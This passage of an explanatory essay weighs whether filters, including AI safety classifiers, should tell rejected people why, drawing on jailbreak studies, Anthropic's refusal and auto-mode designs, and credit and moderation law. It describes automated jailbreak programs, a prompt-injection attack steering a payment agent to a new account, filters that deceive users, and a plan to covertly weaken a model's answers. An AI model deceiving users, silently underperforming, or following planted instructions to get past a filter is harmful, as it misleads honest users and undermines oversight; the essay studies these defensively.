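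$$s = \frac{mr}{mr + f(1-m)}$$

However many attempts the attacker makes, the chance of finding a real success among K checked replies is at most

$$1 - (1 - s)^K$$

With f at 71%, 1,000 attempts produce about 723 apparent successes, of which about 48 are real. An attacker who can check only one has a 6.7% chance of picking a real one. Making 10,000 attempts wouldn't help, because the real and false successes would grow in the same proportion.

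The protection therefore comes entirely from the effort of checking. With five checks the bound rises to 29%, and with 50 to 97%. The attacker has to check about 15 apparent successes to find a real one, which is a serious obstacle if a person has to test each reply by hand but hardly one if a program can do it. Soosahabi and Namsani say that their method may not work where an attacker can verify the result directly. The bank is such a case, because a false "Transfer accepted" is easy to check.

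Tests of the idea used three published attack programs, each with 50 harmful goals and two target models. A separate filter either refused or sent misleading replies.

| Attack program | Confirmed successes with refusals | Confirmed successes with misleading replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz | 20 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| PAIR | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 11 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Much of the drop from 41 successes to 1 happened because the programs accepted a false success and stopped searching. GPTFuzz stopped after six or seven attempts on average, compared with 34 to 38 when it met refusals. A program that kept searching and checking would be harder to fool. Soosahabi and Namsani tried one such change, telling PAIR's judge to expect misleading replies and to require repeated success. PAIR then had 2 confirmed successes in 50, compared with 5 in 50 against refusals. That difference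 is too small to show whether the deception still helped.

Soosahabi and Namsani also calculated what happens if the attacker combines six judges and accepts a reply only if at least four give it a very high score. This lowers f from 71% to 8%, but the judges then miss 18% of real successes instead of 3%. The attacker clearly gains on these figures, although the paper presents the change as a trade-off. The bound rises from 6.7% to 35% with one check and from 29% to 88% with five, and missing some real successes only means making more attempts, which take little effort in this model.

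### When the filter misleads the wrong person

If a filter gives false answers to the requests it flags, some honest users will get them too. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is malicious, and the filter flags 95% of malicious requests and 1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 95 malicious ones and 999 honest ones, so 91% of the false answers go to honest users.

If the service refused the same people instead, they would know and could rephrase the question, complain, or look elsewhere. Someone who gets a plausible but useless answer may not notice the problem. A nurse who asks about a dangerous dose of a drug, for example, could act on the answer. Even users whom the filter never flags have a reason to trust the service less once they know it sometimes deceives people on purpose.

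When Soosahabi and Namsani asked a model without safety training to write the misleading replies, it sometimes produced the harmful content instead. They prefer to scramble the words of the request, have a model expand them into text, and then add a friendly opening and a follow-up question.

They did not study the effects on honest users, and they accept that people may still need a clear refusal. They introduce the strategy as a response to a series of suspicious requests. Deceiving only then would spare someone who triggers the filter once, but not someone whose job repeatedly involves the same sensitive subject. They also suggest that the strategy may suit exchanges between AI programs, where it wouldn't directly confuse a person. But such a program is often working for someone, who would then receive the useless answer secondhand and be even less likely to notice the problem.

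## What AI safety filters say when they refuse

A company that runs a language model has to decide what to tell people whose requests its filters block. Apart from silence, a fixed message reveals the least. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, a filtering service for businesses that build on language models, returns a single text that the business wrote in advance. Anthropic discloses more than that in some places and nothing in others. The table places these systems in the order of answers used for the bank.

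| System | What comes back | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment flags on Claude conversations | Nothing | No visible answer |
| Claude Fable 5, as first planned in June 2026 | A weakened answer with no notice | No visible answer, but it looks like an acceptance |
| Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails | A fixed message | Accepted or rejected |
| Claude's safety classifiers, for developers | A policy area and a sentence of explanation | Broad category |
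| Claude Code's permission check | The reason for the block | Category or failed rule, depending on the reason |

### A category and a sentence

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, lists five categories of refusal. The "cyber" category covers help with cyberattacks, "bio" covers help with biological harm, and "frontier_llm" covers help with building competing AI models. The "reasoning_extraction" category covers attempts to get the model to write out its internal reasoning, and "general_harms" covers the rest of the usage policy. Some refusals fit none of these and come with no category or explanation. Anthropic warns developers that the wording of the explanation can change, so their programs should display it but not rely on it. In the guide's example, the explanation only restates the category.

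If the six kinds of refusal were equally likely, learning which one applied would give an attacker 2.6 bits. But attackers usually know what they asked about, so the label tells them less. Suppose someone who asks for malware is 98% sure that a refusal will be labeled "cyber", with the other five labels equally likely. The label then gives about 0.19 bits on average. It also doesn't show where the boundary lies within the subject, much like the bank's "account limits" message, which covered all ten rules and saved the attacker no probes. The label is probably most useful to an honest user whose work touches two sensitive subjects and who can't tell which one caused the refusal. Filters that give little detail can still be copied, and researchers have imitated commercial AI safety filters from their answers.

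A refusal can also come partway through a reply. The user then sees roughly how much text the classifier allowed before stopping the reply, which the category alone wouldn't show.

Anthropic discloses more about "reasoning_extraction" in the guide than in the refusal. The guide describes the kinds of prompt that usually cause this refusal, many of which a developer could write innocently. It recommends asking for a short explanation of the answer instead. This advice works like a counterfactual, but Anthropic publishes it once for everyone instead of calculating it for each request.

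Anthropic charges for refused requests in the "bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction" categories when a classifier stops them before the model has written anything. The charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Anthropic chose these categories because it measures few false positives in them, so few honest customers pay for a mistake. Refused requests in every category count toward the customer's rate limit. The charge reduces the number of probes an attacker can afford without changing the answers they get, but it would make little difference to someone who needed only a hundred probes.

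These rules apply only to refusals by the classifiers. Anthropic separates them from refusals that the model writes itself, which arrive as ordinary text. A model's own refusal might be one line or several paragraphs about what the model would be willing to do, and the operator can influence the level of detail only through training and instructions.

### Reasons given to an agent

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands for its user. In its auto mode, a classifier checks the riskier actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when the classifier blocks an action, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not work around the block. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company made auto mode the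 default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026 and announced the same change for most of its Claude apps in October.

The task continues after a block, so the agent can recover from a mistaken one, and Anthropic found that it usually needs only one retry. In a sample of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Ending the session each time would make long tasks impractical.

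Claude Code also limits how many rejections an agent can learn from. After three in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user. With 0.4% of harmless actions wrongly blocked, an agent doing only harmless work would take about 5,000 checked actions, on average, to reach 20 blocks. The limit therefore mostly affects agents that keep attempting forbidden actions, although an honest agent could reach it sooner if the classifier kept making the same mistake.

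Users can print the classifier's whole default rule list, which has more than twenty block rules. An outsider still wouldn't know how the classifier will apply them, especially when it judges whether the user authorized an action. Most of its serious mistakes are in those judgments. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action.

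The stated reason for a refusal can reach an attacker indirectly if the agent has started following instructions planted in a web page or file. Anthropic reduces this risk by screening what the agent reads. It also keeps the agent's own arguments and the contents of files and web pages out of the classifier's input, so that they can't influence its decision.

Anthropic reports that in a test by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks with planted instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against Auto-review, a comparable mode in OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. The test is weak evidence about the effect of giving reasons because Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks in advance against an older Claude model, so they don't represent an attacker who reads each reason and adapts. The newer Claude models also resisted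 almost all of the attacks without auto mode's permission check.

### Flags that users don't see

In October 2026, Anthropic described a filter whose verdict users never see. After each reply, Claude assesses whether the conversation involved potentially harmful activity. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that the assessment can include a reason, a category, a priority level and whether Claude refused. Anthropic uses these flags for monitoring and later review. The system has run on much of Claude's traffic since June.

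A self-assessment flag doesn't block anything, so unlike a rejected payment, it has no immediate effect that the user can see. Anthropic leaves blocking to its other filters. If a review later led Anthropic to close an account, the user would learn something, but only after a delay and without knowing which conversation was responsible, as with bans in online games.

On Claude Fable 5, the system finds 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate would be a nuisance in a filter that refused requests, because it would keep blocking honest users. This system doesn't refuse requests, so an honest user whose conversation is flagged can keep working, although someone at Anthropic may later read the conversation.

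### The plan for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It was the first widely available model from a class that the company had previously considered too dangerous to release, mainly because of its hacking ability. The new filters were visible for some subjects. In the launch post, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, Anthropic promised to have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), and to tell users whenever this happened.

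*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic planned a different approach for requests about developing cutting-edge language models. According to the model's safety document, Fable would still answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would deliberately make it less effective without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and argued that the restriction would avoid helping those most willing to break its terms.

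An attacker would have learned very little from a weakened answer, because a poor answer could have come from either the filter or the ordinary limits of the model. Honest users would have had the same doubt. Only about 3 requests in 10,000 would have received a weakened answer, but any machine learning researcher who got a poor answer would have had to wonder whether the filter had caused it.

Many of the objections were about this secrecy. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, as saying that a model is "categorically misaligned" if it becomes less intelligent without notifying him. Critics also worried that academics benchmarking Fable on machine learning tasks might have measured the filter's effect and reported it as the model's ability.

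Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, as arguing that Anthropic would increase the imbalance of power by using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress.

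Anthropic reversed the plan the day after the release. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the statement in which the company explained its original reasoning: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Making them robust takes time. Anthropic could aim invisible safeguards more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives. It called this choice the wrong tradeoff and apologized.

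The original reasoning, that an invisible filter can stay narrow for longer, makes sense but is incomplete. If attackers can see which requests a filter stops, they can look for similar ones that it misses. The operator then has to widen the filter to catch those too, and it stops more legitimate requests.

But an operator with an invisible filter also loses a way to find mistakes. On the day of the reversal, *Understanding AI*'s reporter asked Fable "What is protein?" and saw the model switch to Opus 4.8. By the time the article appeared, Fable was answering the question normally. If Fable had instead given a slightly worse answer, the error would have been harder to report, and outsiders would have had trouble checking Anthropic's claim of very few false positives.

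Under the new policy, flagged requests about developing language models visibly switch to Opus 4.8, and developers receive a reason for the refusal. Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. By September, it was listing "frontier_llm" among the categories with few false positives. Any increase caused by making the filter visible may therefore have been temporary, although the number could also be low because few people ask about the subject.

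In a note added to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert wrote that the change addressed a key concern but didn't fully restore trust. Willison welcomed it but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

### A refusal that the attacker also reads

Some visible refusals can help an attacker more than others. Man and colleagues, most of them at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, tested this on agents that act for a user, for example by making payments. The attacker is a third party who can alter the messages and documents the agent reads. A filter checks each action before it happens and has its own copy of the user's request, which the attacker can't change. When the filter rejects an action, the agent, the user and the attacker can all read the refusal message.

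In their main example, a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notices and adjust the rent payment. A notice raises the rent from 1,100 to 1,200 euros, and an attacker has added an instruction to send the money to a new account. The agent proposes to pay 1,200 euros to that account, and the filter rejects the payment. It could send one of three messages:

- **A fixed refusal.** The agent learns only that it can't complete the request as it stands, and gives up. The attack fails, but the user's rent payment doesn't change.
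- **The rule that failed.** The filter explains that the new account appears only in the notice, and that a recipient must appear in at least two transaction records. The agent looks for a second record, and the attacker supplies a forged one.
- **A reason based on the user's request.** The filter points out that the last payment was 1,100 euros to the old account, and that the user's request covers a change in the amount but not in the recipient. The agent then pays 1,200 euros to the old account.

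The third message identifies the faulty part of the payment and, much like a counterfactual, gives enough information to work out a version that would pass. The attacker can read the message but can't use it, because the accepted payment goes to the landlord. To get a different payment accepted, the attacker would have to change the filter's copy of the user's request, which the attacker can't access. The second message is more dangerous because it states a condition that the attacker can satisfy by making something up.

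### What the FORK experiment found

In a method they call FORK, Man and colleagues gave the filter general instructions and let it improve by facing an attacker, rather than writing down every safe message in advance. For training, they wrote 65 pairs of goals, each with one honest and one harmful goal in the same simulated environment. A language model playing the attacker made five attempts at each harmful goal, reading the filter's messages as it went. A program checked whether the harmful or honest action had taken place.

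After each round, the same language model that had played the attacker used the records to revise the filter's written guidance. It could change the guidance on what to disclose if an attack had exploited a message, or on what to allow if the filter had refused an honest action. The attacker's guidance improved in the same way, but only from information a real attacker could see. The models' weights stayed fixed throughout.

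The main comparison used 474 test scenarios with an honest user and an attacker. The attacker had five attempts at each and could adapt to every message.

| Filter | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% |
| Fixed refusal | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Untrained explanations | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Trained with FORK | 31.1% | 68.4% |

When an untrained filter explained its refusals instead of giving a fixed refusal, about 43 more attacks succeeded and users completed about seven more of their tasks. With this many scenarios, the difference of seven could easily be chance, but the difference of 43 is much less likely to be. The additional attacks succeeded even though the untrained filter had instructions not to reveal how it detected attacks and not to suggest steps that an attacker could satisfy with a mere claim. The trained filter was about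 as safe as the fixed refusal, and users completed nearly ten percentage points more of their tasks.

Man and colleagues also ran a test with attack text fixed in advance, and untrained explanations raised attack success only from 1.2% to 2.7%. The researchers take this as a sign that explanations are harmful when the attacker reads them. That is probably right, but the rate still more than doubled. The agent also reads the explanations, and if it is already following the attacker's instructions, it might use them to revise a harmful action to get past the filter without further help from the attacker.

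When another version of the training hid the filter's messages from the attacker, 39.5% of attacks on the resulting filter succeeded, about the same as with untrained explanations. This suggests that when the attacker could read the messages, the filter learned to write safer ones based on which messages the attacker had exploited.

FORK trains both the filter's decisions and its messages, so comparing the three filters in the table doesn't isolate the effect of the messages. Another experiment, with a stronger model as the filter, separated the two. With trained decisions and a fixed refusal, 22.6% of attacks succeeded and users completed 60.1% of their tasks. Adding the trained messages left attack success almost unchanged, at 22.1%, and raised task completion to 86.1%. This is the paper's strongest evidence that a well-chosen reason can help the user without helping the attacker.

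Man and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the differences between versions could be due to chance. Their test attacker adapted during its attempts but could not prepare against the finished filter, and they acknowledge that a more patient attacker might find weaknesses. The method also depends on the filter receiving the user's real request through a channel an attacker can't tamper with.

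Basing a message on the user's request gives no protection when the user is the attacker. The bank's attacker and someone asking a chatbot for malware are both in this position, since they want to know which request would have passed. Man and colleagues tested 203 scenarios of this kind, in which the filter had no trusted request to refer to. FORK still reduced the share of successful attacks from 55–77% without a filter to 15–35%, depending on the models. But every request in these scenarios was harmful, so we can't tell from them whether the messages would have helped an honest person. FORK is therefore better evidence for explaining blocks to an agent like Claude Code than for giving detailed reasons to whoever sends a request.

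## Should a rejected person be told why?

A bank that rejects a transfer often can't tell whether the sender is an attacker looking for its limits or a customer trying to pay rent, so anything it tells rejected customers also reaches attackers.

### The case for secrecy

Stated reasons let an attacker learn the rule with fewer probes. With them, learning the bank's ten limits takes ten probes, or even one, instead of 100.

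Even if attackers are rare, they may also receive most of the explanations, because they probe the classifier with many attempts. Suppose one of a bank's 1,000 customers is an attacker. Each honest customer sends two transfers a month, and the bank rejects 1% of them. The attacker sends 100, and the bank rejects half. The honest customers get about 20 rejections a month in total and the attacker gets 50, so if the bank explains every rejection, about 71% of its explanations go to the attacker.

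That person can sell what they learn, and the cost of the fraud falls partly on people who never asked the bank for an explanation. Discord's *Transparency in Moderation*, a guide for people who run chat communities, makes a milder version of the argument, that too much transparency may lead users to test the limits of the rules.

A bank can leave the reason for rejecting a transfer out of its automatic message and still explain it to a customer who calls, after checking the caller's identity. Someone using a stolen account would find making that call harder than sending another probe.

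### The case for disclosure

The rejected person may be the only one who can spot a mistake. If a lender's file contains someone else's unpaid debt, the lender has no reason to doubt it. The applicant would recognize the error, but only if the lender mentioned the debt. An applicant who doesn't know the reason also can't argue against it in an appeal, and someone who broke a rule by accident may break it again.

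Many people can't work out the reason for themselves. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed their posts (*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*). Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand why it had happened. Users who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again.

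Secrecy also hurts honest people more than attackers. If the bank hides its reasons, an attacker can make up for them by sending about 90 extra probes, but an honest customer who applies for one mortgage in ten years can't do that and is left with no explanation. This is probably the best argument for disclosure, although it is weaker where the operator can stop an attacker from sending those extra probes.

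People can also pool what they know. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a project that collected data from the German public to reverse-engineer SCHUFA, a secret credit score. It also quotes an earlier paper in which Hardt and colleagues warned that secrecy is "not a robust solution" because information leaks and outsiders can learn from the outcomes.

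Supporters of disclosure often add that a filter that fails once people know its rules was weak already. This argument comes from cryptography.

### Is a threshold a key or a design?

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of requirements for military ciphers. The best known, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army has to share the design with many people, so it will probably leak, and a design takes much longer to replace than a key.

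A threshold resembles a key in that the operator can change it in seconds without rebuilding the system.

But someone who tries a wrong key doesn't find out whether the right one is higher or lower. The bank's ten limits have $2^{100}$ possible settings, as many as a 100-bit key. Trying keys one at a time would take about $6 \times 10^{29}$ attempts on average, while bisecting the limits takes 100 probes.

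An operator can also pick a key at random, but a limit has to separate good transfers from bad ones. If the bank could set the limit on quantity 3 anywhere from 593 to 632 without harming its service, it would have only 40 values to choose from, or 5.3 bits, and an attacker could stay below 593. In most respects, a limit is therefore part of the design, and the bank should plan for attackers to learn it.

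Kerckhoffs asked for systems that could survive exposure, not for anyone to expose them, so his principle doesn't mean the bank should publish its classifier. Cryptographers have ciphers that remain strong after publication, but there may be no equivalent for spam. Some wording identifies spam only until spammers learn to avoid it. A filter that takes attackers a month to get around may be weak, but it still prevents losses during that month.

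### Four legal answers

| Law | Decision | What the operator has to say |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US) | A lender refuses credit | The specific principal reasons |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 (EU) | A platform removes a post or suspends an account, for example | A statement of reasons, except for "deceptive high-volume commercial content" |
| General Data Protection Regulation, Article 15 (EU) | A company makes an automated decision using personal data | On request, which data it used and how |
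| Bank Secrecy Act, 31 USC 5318(g)(2) (US) | A financial institution reports a suspicious transaction | Nothing that would reveal the report |

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, publishes the credit rule in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. A lender must give a rejected applicant its principal reasons or explain how to request them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. According to the official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender used, so a lender can't mislead attackers with false ones. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. For example, it can cite "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

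These reasons therefore resemble the names of failed rules without the limits. The commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. If a lender scored 20 factors and named four, there would be 4,845 possible lists, so the reasons could carry up to about 12 bits of information. In the earlier example, withholding the numbers gave the bank little protection, since the attacker still needed only ten probes. Probing is harder for a loan applicant, because the lender can take 30 days to answer and normally checks the applicant's identity.

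Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the European rule that online platforms must explain removals, which exempts roughly what most people call spam. Attackers send many of the rejected requests in that category. But a platform decides whether the exemption applies by making the same judgment that the user may want to dispute. An honest shop that a platform mistakes for a spammer may therefore get no explanation, although it needs one more than most. The exemption doesn't fully hide the reason from spammers either. If a platform explains every other removal, an unexplained one suggests that it classed the post as spam.

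In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to weigh explaining an automated decision to a customer against protecting a company's trade secrets. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains that the customer could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet argued that its calculation was a trade secret. According to datenschutz notizen, Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would endanger such secrets.

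The Court ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. According to Mondaq's summary, the description must be clear enough for the person to understand which of their data the company used and how. The company doesn't have to hand over the algorithm. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or data protection authority can examine the information privately and decide how much the person should see. This lets the court or authority check the rule without giving a possible attacker information to probe it with.

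The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual. It is easier to understand than a formula, but if the rule is linear, an exact answer can reveal the formula.

The law on suspicious activity reports requires the most secrecy. FinCEN's *Disclosure Prohibited*, from the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, explains that money services businesses must not tell anyone involved in a transaction that they have reported it, or disclose any information that would reveal the report. The businesses can still share the report with law enforcement and regulators (FinCEN, 2010).

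This law requires a bank to keep the existence of a report secret, but not every reason for rejecting a transfer. But if a bank explained all its ordinary rejections and withheld the reason only after filing a report, customers could infer that it had filed one. To prevent that, the bank also has to withhold reasons from some customers it doesn't suspect.

### Improving and gaming

Honest people also change what they do to pass. A loan applicant who hears that lenders prefer long credit histories may keep an old card open. Researchers call the study of this behavior strategic classification. In the standard model, the decision-maker announces a rule, and people change their features if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes.

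Whether this is a problem depends on whether the change makes the person a better borrower. Suppose a lender earns 10 dollars when a borrower repays and loses 40 when one defaults, so it breaks even if 80% of borrowers repay. An applicant with a 75% chance of repaying is two points short of the threshold. She can gain them by opening another credit card, which takes ten minutes, or by paying off some of her debts, which takes months.

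| What the applicant does | Chance that she repays | Lender's average result if it then accepts her |
|---|---|---|
| Opens another card | 75% | loses 2.50 dollars |
| Pays off some debt | 85% | earns 2.50 dollars |

If the lender publishes all its weights, a rejected applicant will probably open a new credit card to raise her score. If it tells her only that her debts are too high, she may pay some off, which benefits both her and the lender. So a true but partial reason can work better than full disclosure or silence. The lender could also stop giving points for cards and then publish the whole rule, but it would lose some accuracy if the number of cards helped predict repayment among people who weren't trying to raise their score.

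### When hiding the rule harms the decision-maker

Ghalme and colleagues show that secrecy can hurt the lender even if every change people make is gaming. Suppose applicants are creditworthy if some measure of their finances is at least 10, and anyone can raise that measure by up to 2 without becoming more creditworthy. A lender that expects this sets its threshold at 12. If everyone knows the threshold, all the creditworthy applicants reach it and the others can't, so the lender makes no mistakes.

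Now suppose the lender hides the threshold and applicants think it is 11.5. Those who start between 10 and 11.5 stop at 11.5, and those between 11.5 and 12 change nothing. The lender rejects them all, although all are creditworthy. An error of only half a point makes the lender lose everyone in a two-point range. An estimate of 12.5 would do less damage. Only applicants between 10 and 10.5 would fail, because they would think the threshold was out of reach.

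Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the lender's error rate with a hidden rule minus its error rate with a public one. They prove that hiding the rule raises the error rate if it changes the verdict for more than twice as many applicants as the public rule misjudges. For example, if the public rule gets 4% of verdicts wrong and hiding it changes 10% of verdicts, at most 4 of those 10 percentage points can be corrections. At least 6 are new mistakes, so the error rate rises to at least 6%.

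They also simulated the effect using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending website. Each applicant tried to infer the hidden rule from earlier decisions. Hiding the rule raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw only a few decisions, and by about 4 points when each could study 4,096. Applicants with few useful contacts did worst. One simulated user would have been approved on her true details, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she changed her details and the lender rejected her.

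This is a good argument against raising a threshold to allow for gaming and then hiding it, but a weaker one against secrecy in general. A lender that could predict what applicants believed could set its threshold accordingly, and in one simulated population hiding the rule made the lender more accurate. The loan data also labeled a request "creditworthy" if Prosper had given it a good grade, whether or not the borrower later repaid. Most importantly, the model assumes that changing one's features is difficult. A public threshold of 12 wouldn't stop a fraudster who could easily report any number, so the result applies better to loans than to spam.

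*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) examines partial disclosure, in which the decision-maker says something true but incomplete about its rule. It finds that partial disclosure can make decisions more accurate even though it makes gaming easier. The paper also describes related work by Bechavod and colleagues on people who can see only the scores of others like themselves. In that setting, groups with less access to useful examples get worse results, much like Prosper's poorly connected users.

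### What explanations do for honest users

Much of the evidence on how people respond to reasons comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators remove many posts and explain some of the removals. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) studied a sample of 32 million posts and found that explaining a removal was associated with lower odds that moderators would remove the user's later posts. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which suggests that an operator could give useful reasons automatically.

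The study was observational, so the explanations may not have caused the improvement. Moderators choose when to explain. If they explain removals to newcomers who seem sincere and silently delete spam, the people who get explanations would have behaved better anyway. Communities that explain their decisions may also have clearer rules, which could account for some of the improvement.

A newer study has the same limitation. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes research by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu on about 10,000 Reddit users. Users broke fewer rules after having a post removed, and the effect was stronger if they received an explanation or guidelines.

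Fewer removals could also mean that users have learned to evade the rules. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) note in *Who, Why, and How* that earlier research left this question open. Their own study of 11.8 million moderation events can't settle it either, because they count users as compliant if they keep posting and moderators rarely act against them again, which would also be true of successful evaders. They found that detailed explanations were associated with less resistance after routine violations but could backfire after serious ones, possibly because the explanations helped users evade the rules or annoyed them.

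A randomized experiment avoids the problem of moderators choosing whom to help. Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (*Post Guidance for Online Communities*, 2024) tested a Reddit feature that checks a post against a community's rules while the user is still writing it. For example, if titles must end with a question mark, a user whose title doesn't have one sees a message and can't submit the post until they add it. They randomly chose which of 97,616 people in 33 communities had the feature.

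| Outcome | Change with the feature |
|---|---|
| Posts submitted | −13% |
| Posts still up after 72 hours | +5.8% |
| Posts removed by the automatic filter | −34.9% |
| Posts removed by human moderators | no significant change |

A submitted post was about 22% more likely to stay up, calculated from the first two rows. Posts also received more votes and comments, so most of the improvement was probably real. But human moderators removed about as many posts as before even though fewer were submitted, so some users may have reworded bad posts just enough to pass the automatic check.

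The feature checked the draft after every change, so anyone could probe the rules freely and see the reasons for the results. Communities still got more acceptable posts, and their moderators had less work. This is strong evidence for disclosing rules about things like formatting to a mostly honest group, but it is little help in deciding whether to disclose rules meant to stop determined attackers.

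Reddit moderators often explain removals publicly, so an attacker could read their explanations without submitting a test post. In *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023) compared people who had commented in a discussion where a removal was explained to similar people who hadn't. The first group later posted more, but the quality of their posts didn't significantly improve.

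### What the answer depends on

The two sides disagree first about how many of the people who receive reasons are attackers. Suppose an explanation is worth 50 dollars to an honest customer and costs the bank 450 dollars if an attacker gets it. Explaining is worthwhile if attackers receive fewer than 10% of the explanations. In the earlier example, they received 71%. If the bank explained only the first rejection on each account each month, the attacker would get one explanation instead of 50, while honest customers would still get nearly all of their 20, so the attacker's share would fall to about 5%.

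This works only if the bank can stop one person from opening many accounts and a single explanation doesn't reveal too much, as a list of every exceeded limit would. A lender that checks identities can meet both conditions fairly easily, but an email provider can't expect spammers to stick to one address.

The two sides also tend to have different rules in mind. If the only way to pass is to pay off a debt or add a missing document, the operator wants people to know and follow the rule. But if a spammer can pass by replacing one word, publishing the rule mainly helps the spammer. Many classifiers use both kinds of rule, so an operator could explain some rejections fully and others only in general terms. A vague explanation would then reveal that the person had failed a rule of the second kind, though not which rule.

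Finally, a reason may be specific to the person without revealing much about the rule. "Our records show an unpaid phone bill of 300 dollars from March" lets an applicant say that the bill isn't theirs. It doesn't reveal how much the bill counted or where the threshold is, and is of little use to anyone else. In the FORK experiment, reasons based on the user's own request helped the user without helping an outside attacker.

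A reason that cites a single fact, such as a debt of 300 dollars, is better for correcting a mistake than for learning how to pass. An applicant who does owe the money still doesn't know whether paying it would be enough. If a model rejected someone because of hundreds of small signals, there may be no single fact to report.
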